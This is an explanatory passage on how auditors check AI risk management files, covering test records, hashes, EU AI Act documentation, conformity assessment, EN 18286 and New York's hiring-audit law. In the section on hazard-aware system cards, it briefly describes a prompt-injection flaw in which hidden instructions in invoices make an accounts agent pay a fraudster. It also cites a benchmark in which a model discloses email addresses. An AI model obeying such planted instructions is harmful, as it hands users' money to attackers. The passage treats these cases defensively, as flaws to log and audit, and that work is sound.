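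The company can still claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% if the detector misses no more than 38 of 1,000 faults. Repeating the original 300-fault test would need fewer faults, but a detector whose true miss rate equals the one measured in the original test would fail the repeat by chance about four times in ten.

The rule wouldn't detect a drought, because dry vegetation doesn't affect how many faults the detector misses. The company needs a separate trigger for that assumption, such as a review whenever the authorities declare an extreme fire risk in the region.

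## What can an auditor check?

The grid company's rule for retesting its fault detector protects people only if the company follows it. An auditor checking whether it does usually arrives long after the engineers made their decisions, and has to rely on the risk management file, which is the set of records that risk management produces. It includes the list of hazards and what the team did about each one. A good file has traceability, meaning that a reader can follow each entry to the ones it depends on, from hazard to test to decision.

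### One hazard in the file

Take the AI hazard "lack of robustness". In an earlier example, the fault detector found only 80% of faults in noisy recordings until engineers put a noise filter in front of the model. With invented details, the file could contain these entries:

| Record | Entry | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | Nearby equipment adds noise to the measurements. The team excluded deliberate attacks and explained why. | Whether the team considered other disturbances |
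| Criterion | 3 March: the detector must find at least 84% of faults in noisy recordings and 88% in the original ones | Whether the team chose the limits after seeing the results |
| Test data | Noisy set 2, with 1,000 faults | Whether both tests used the same recordings |
| Model version | Detector 1.4 | Whether the results describe the detector now in use |
| First result | 12 May: 80% on noisy recordings, fail | What the treatment changed |
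| Treatment | Noise filter 1.0 | What to look for in the installed system |
| Second result | 9 June: 85% noisy, 89% original, pass | Whether the treatment worked |
| Acceptance | 20 June: the head of grid safety accepts the remaining risk of fire and gives reasons | Who is answerable for the decision |

If the company lost the second result but kept the detector, the filter and the recordings, the auditor can run the test again. But without a reliable date for the criterion, the auditor can confirm only that the result of 85 exceeds the criterion of 84, not that the company chose 84 beforehand.

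The link to the model version is the easiest to lose without noticing. Suppose engineers retrain the detector in July and still call it 1.4. Every entry in the file remains true, but the passing result now applies to a detector the company no longer uses. If nobody kept a copy of the old detector, the auditor can't check the claim.

Dates and version numbers are also easy to alter. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting records of where data came from with cryptographic hashes or digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the company sends the hash of its criterion to an outside party on 3 March, it can later prove that it had written the criterion by then. A hash kept only on the company's computers is weaker evidence, because someone could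 replace both the file and the hash.

The auditor also needs to know how many times the team ran the test. If 20 inadequate versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the file contains only the successful run, the auditor can't tell whether the team passed on its first attempt.

The last entry should name a person with the authority to refuse. For the largest general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement and includes a checklist. The grid company could divide responsibility the same way. An auditor can learn little from the signature if the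 manager who promised a launch date is also the only person who checks the evidence and accepts the risk.

### Process, evidence and safety

An auditor might want to know whether the company followed its process, whether the evidence is genuine, or whether the system is safe. The file is most useful for checking the process and least useful for judging safety.

An auditor can check the process by comparing dates, signatures and version numbers. In the example, these records show that the criterion came before the test, the failure led to a treatment, and a named person accepted the remaining risk. The auditor doesn't need to understand neural networks to see this.

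To check that the evidence is genuine, the auditor has to repeat some of the tests. Suppose a file contains 100 test results and the company made up ten of them. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one made-up result. If the company made up only one, the chance is 20%. It therefore makes sense to repeat the tests for the most severe hazards first and choose the others at random.

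Judging safety is harder, even when every entry is genuine. The detector found 850 of the 1,000 faults in the noisy recordings, which meets the criterion. But with 95% confidence, the auditor can conclude only that it finds at least 83% of such faults. To support a claim of 84%, the detector would have to find the same share of about 3,500 test faults. The auditor would also have to judge whether the simulated noise resembles real noise, whether 84% is enough to prevent fires, and whether the team overlooked a hazard.

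Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how an auditor can turn a general requirement into a measured finding. Their example is the risk that a language model reveals personal information. Someone gives the model email addresses, and the auditor measures how often it repeats them. GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, revealed none when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure. It revealed the address in 51% of trials with one example and 84% with three. Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 and uses the worst, which gives the model an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide how much more often the model reveals addresses when the prompt contains examples.

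The figures are old and come from a published benchmark rather than an audit of a working product, so they serve here only to illustrate the method. The grade depends on thresholds that Eticas set and describes as a first attempt. A disclosure rate of 60% is enough for the highest severity, but the threshold drops to 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training, because users don't know that the information is there. Eticas has published the thresholds for this example but keeps most of the others private, so an outsider can check how it reached this E but not how it reached most of its other grades.

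### Documents and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to produce much of this file. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

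Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider must write the **technical documentation** before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and design, the origin of its data, human oversight, the risk management system, and the changes the provider makes during the system's life. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible. These requirements cover most of the entries for the noise test. Annex IV doesn't specifically require the date on which the team fixed its criterion, but a provider will need that date to show that it set its thresholds before testing, as Article 9 requires.

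**Logs** automatically record events while the system runs. High-risk systems must be able to produce them so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor the system after launch. For the grid detector, useful logs would include each alarm, the measurements that triggered it, the model version and the operator's response.

The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for logs is generally six months. Investigators who start work eight months after a fire may therefore have the detector's design documents but no record of what it did that night. The grid company would be wise to keep its logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

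Access depends on who the auditor is. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on sale, can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A private auditor sees whatever the contract with the provider allows.

### When providers may assess themselves

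Before launch, a high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment, which determines whether it meets the Act's requirements. In some cases a notified body has to take part. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the job. The 2024 text divides the work as follows:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool or safety component of a power grid | The provider |
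| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition, whose provider fully applies the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider doesn't or can't fully apply them | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product specifies |

A provider that assesses itself verifies its quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. If it later makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment.

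No outsider has to read the file of a recruitment tool before employers start using it. The first outsider to read it may be an authority investigating a complaint. Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue at the notified bodies, but it relies on the provider to find fault with a product it wants to sell.

### The quality management standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. EN 18286 sets out what such a system needs. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard isn't specific to any sector.

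CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

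The presumption of conformity that can come with such a reference shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to show that a provider following the standard has broken the law (European Commission, *General FAQ*). However, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Following EN 18286 therefore doesn't create a presumption that the grid company has managed the risk of fire properly. That presumption would require a standard on risk management, and prEN 18228 is still a draft.

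In that wording, the presumption for high-risk systems covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which ends with Article 15. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which is in Section 3. On this text alone, a provider shouldn't assume that following EN 18286 is enough to show that it meets Article 17.

Certificates for older standards don't show full compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the article with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It found that neither standard covers the reporting of serious incidents, communication with authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act.

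An auditor can use EN 18286 to check how a company works, which is easier to standardise than how well a model performs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI standards are hard to write partly because AI systems depend on data and their behaviour has a random element. A company with an excellent procedure for approving test thresholds could still approve a bad threshold.

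Outsiders may also want to check how the standards were developed. In July 2025, a campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) identifies the group as Corporate Europe Observatory, and CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* gives its main objection, that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings. During the inquiry, the Ombudsman asked whether the Commission had enough in-house expertise to review the standards' substance.

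The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case page that carries the European Commission's reply, but two days later the European Ombudsman published its request for more transparency. The request is reasonable because a standard with a presumption of conformity influences what counts as obeying the law. If nobody can find out who proposed a clause or why, the standard lacks the traceability that auditors expect of a company's file.

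### Hazard logs and guiding questions

Two recent proposals could make files easier to check. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a Hazard-Aware System Card. A system card is a public document that describes an AI system and its intended use, test results and limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such cards, but they are hard to compare because their structure varies.

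The new card would add a running record of safety and security flaws that the developer has fixed. Each safety flaw would get an AI Safety Hazard ID, modelled on the CVE numbers that identify security flaws in software. For example, an accounts agent might have a flaw that lets hidden instructions in invoices make it pay a fraudster. A customer could use the ID to look up whether its version of the agent has the flaw and which version fixes it. An auditor could use the ID to check that the provider's private file lists the same flaw.

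A log of fixed flaws can't include flaws nobody has found, and a provider that searches harder will have a longer log. If customers treat a long log as a sign of a bad product, providers will have a reason to search less. The log would be more informative if it also showed how much each version was tested.

Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a toolkit of guiding questions for recruitment systems. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist, with questions meant to make developers think about whether their evidence is adequate. They apply it to a system in which another company's language model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist before a recruiter makes the final decision.

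The toolkit shows that better record-keeping can't fill every gap in what a company knows about its AI system. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for it, but may know little about how the language model's developer trained the model. Some of that information is secret, and even an open model's workings are hard to interpret. If an auditor asks whether the model's training data disadvantaged women, the company may be unable to answer.

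The company can still test the whole recruitment system, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. Such tests show some of the system's behaviour but are a weak substitute for information about its causes. The company can also use a fixed version of the model and require, in its contract, notice of any changes. The checklist itself also needs an empirical evaluation, which Punzi and colleagues leave to future work.

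### What compulsory audits have achieved

Since 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires.

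The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether theirs qualifies. But an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Requiring employers to publish a short statement that they don't use a covered tool would have let outsiders tell the two apart.

Official checks missed problems too, and what they find depends heavily on how closely the inspector looks. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

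Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Unlike employers in New York, these companies are few and well known, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. The harder problem will be what the auditors measure, because if they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

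### Does documentation become paperwork?

The most serious objection to this record-keeping is that it can replace the work it is supposed to describe, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. A team that has to fill in a form for every hazard may copy last year's answers, and a long file can make a careless company look diligent. Records also take time. If each of the 40 checks in AI Hazard Management took half a day to write up, the team would spend 20 working days on them, and many of the write-ups would need updating whenever the team retrained the model. This would burden a small company more than a large one.

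Without records, nobody outside the team could discover that it had chosen the pass mark after the test or tested a different model. Records also make deception harder, because a company that invents a test result has to invent matching data, versions and dates, and someone who repeats the test may expose the fabrication.

On balance, documentation is worth the effort, provided that somebody uses the records. Software can reduce the work by automatically saving the date, model version, test data and result of every run, including the failures. People then need to write only the parts that require judgement, such as why they excluded a hazard or accepted a risk.

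An auditor can look for signs that the records influenced the work. In a real project, some tests fail, some treatments don't help, and someone occasionally postpones a launch. If the file shows a passing first test for every hazard, the auditor should ask to see the raw results.
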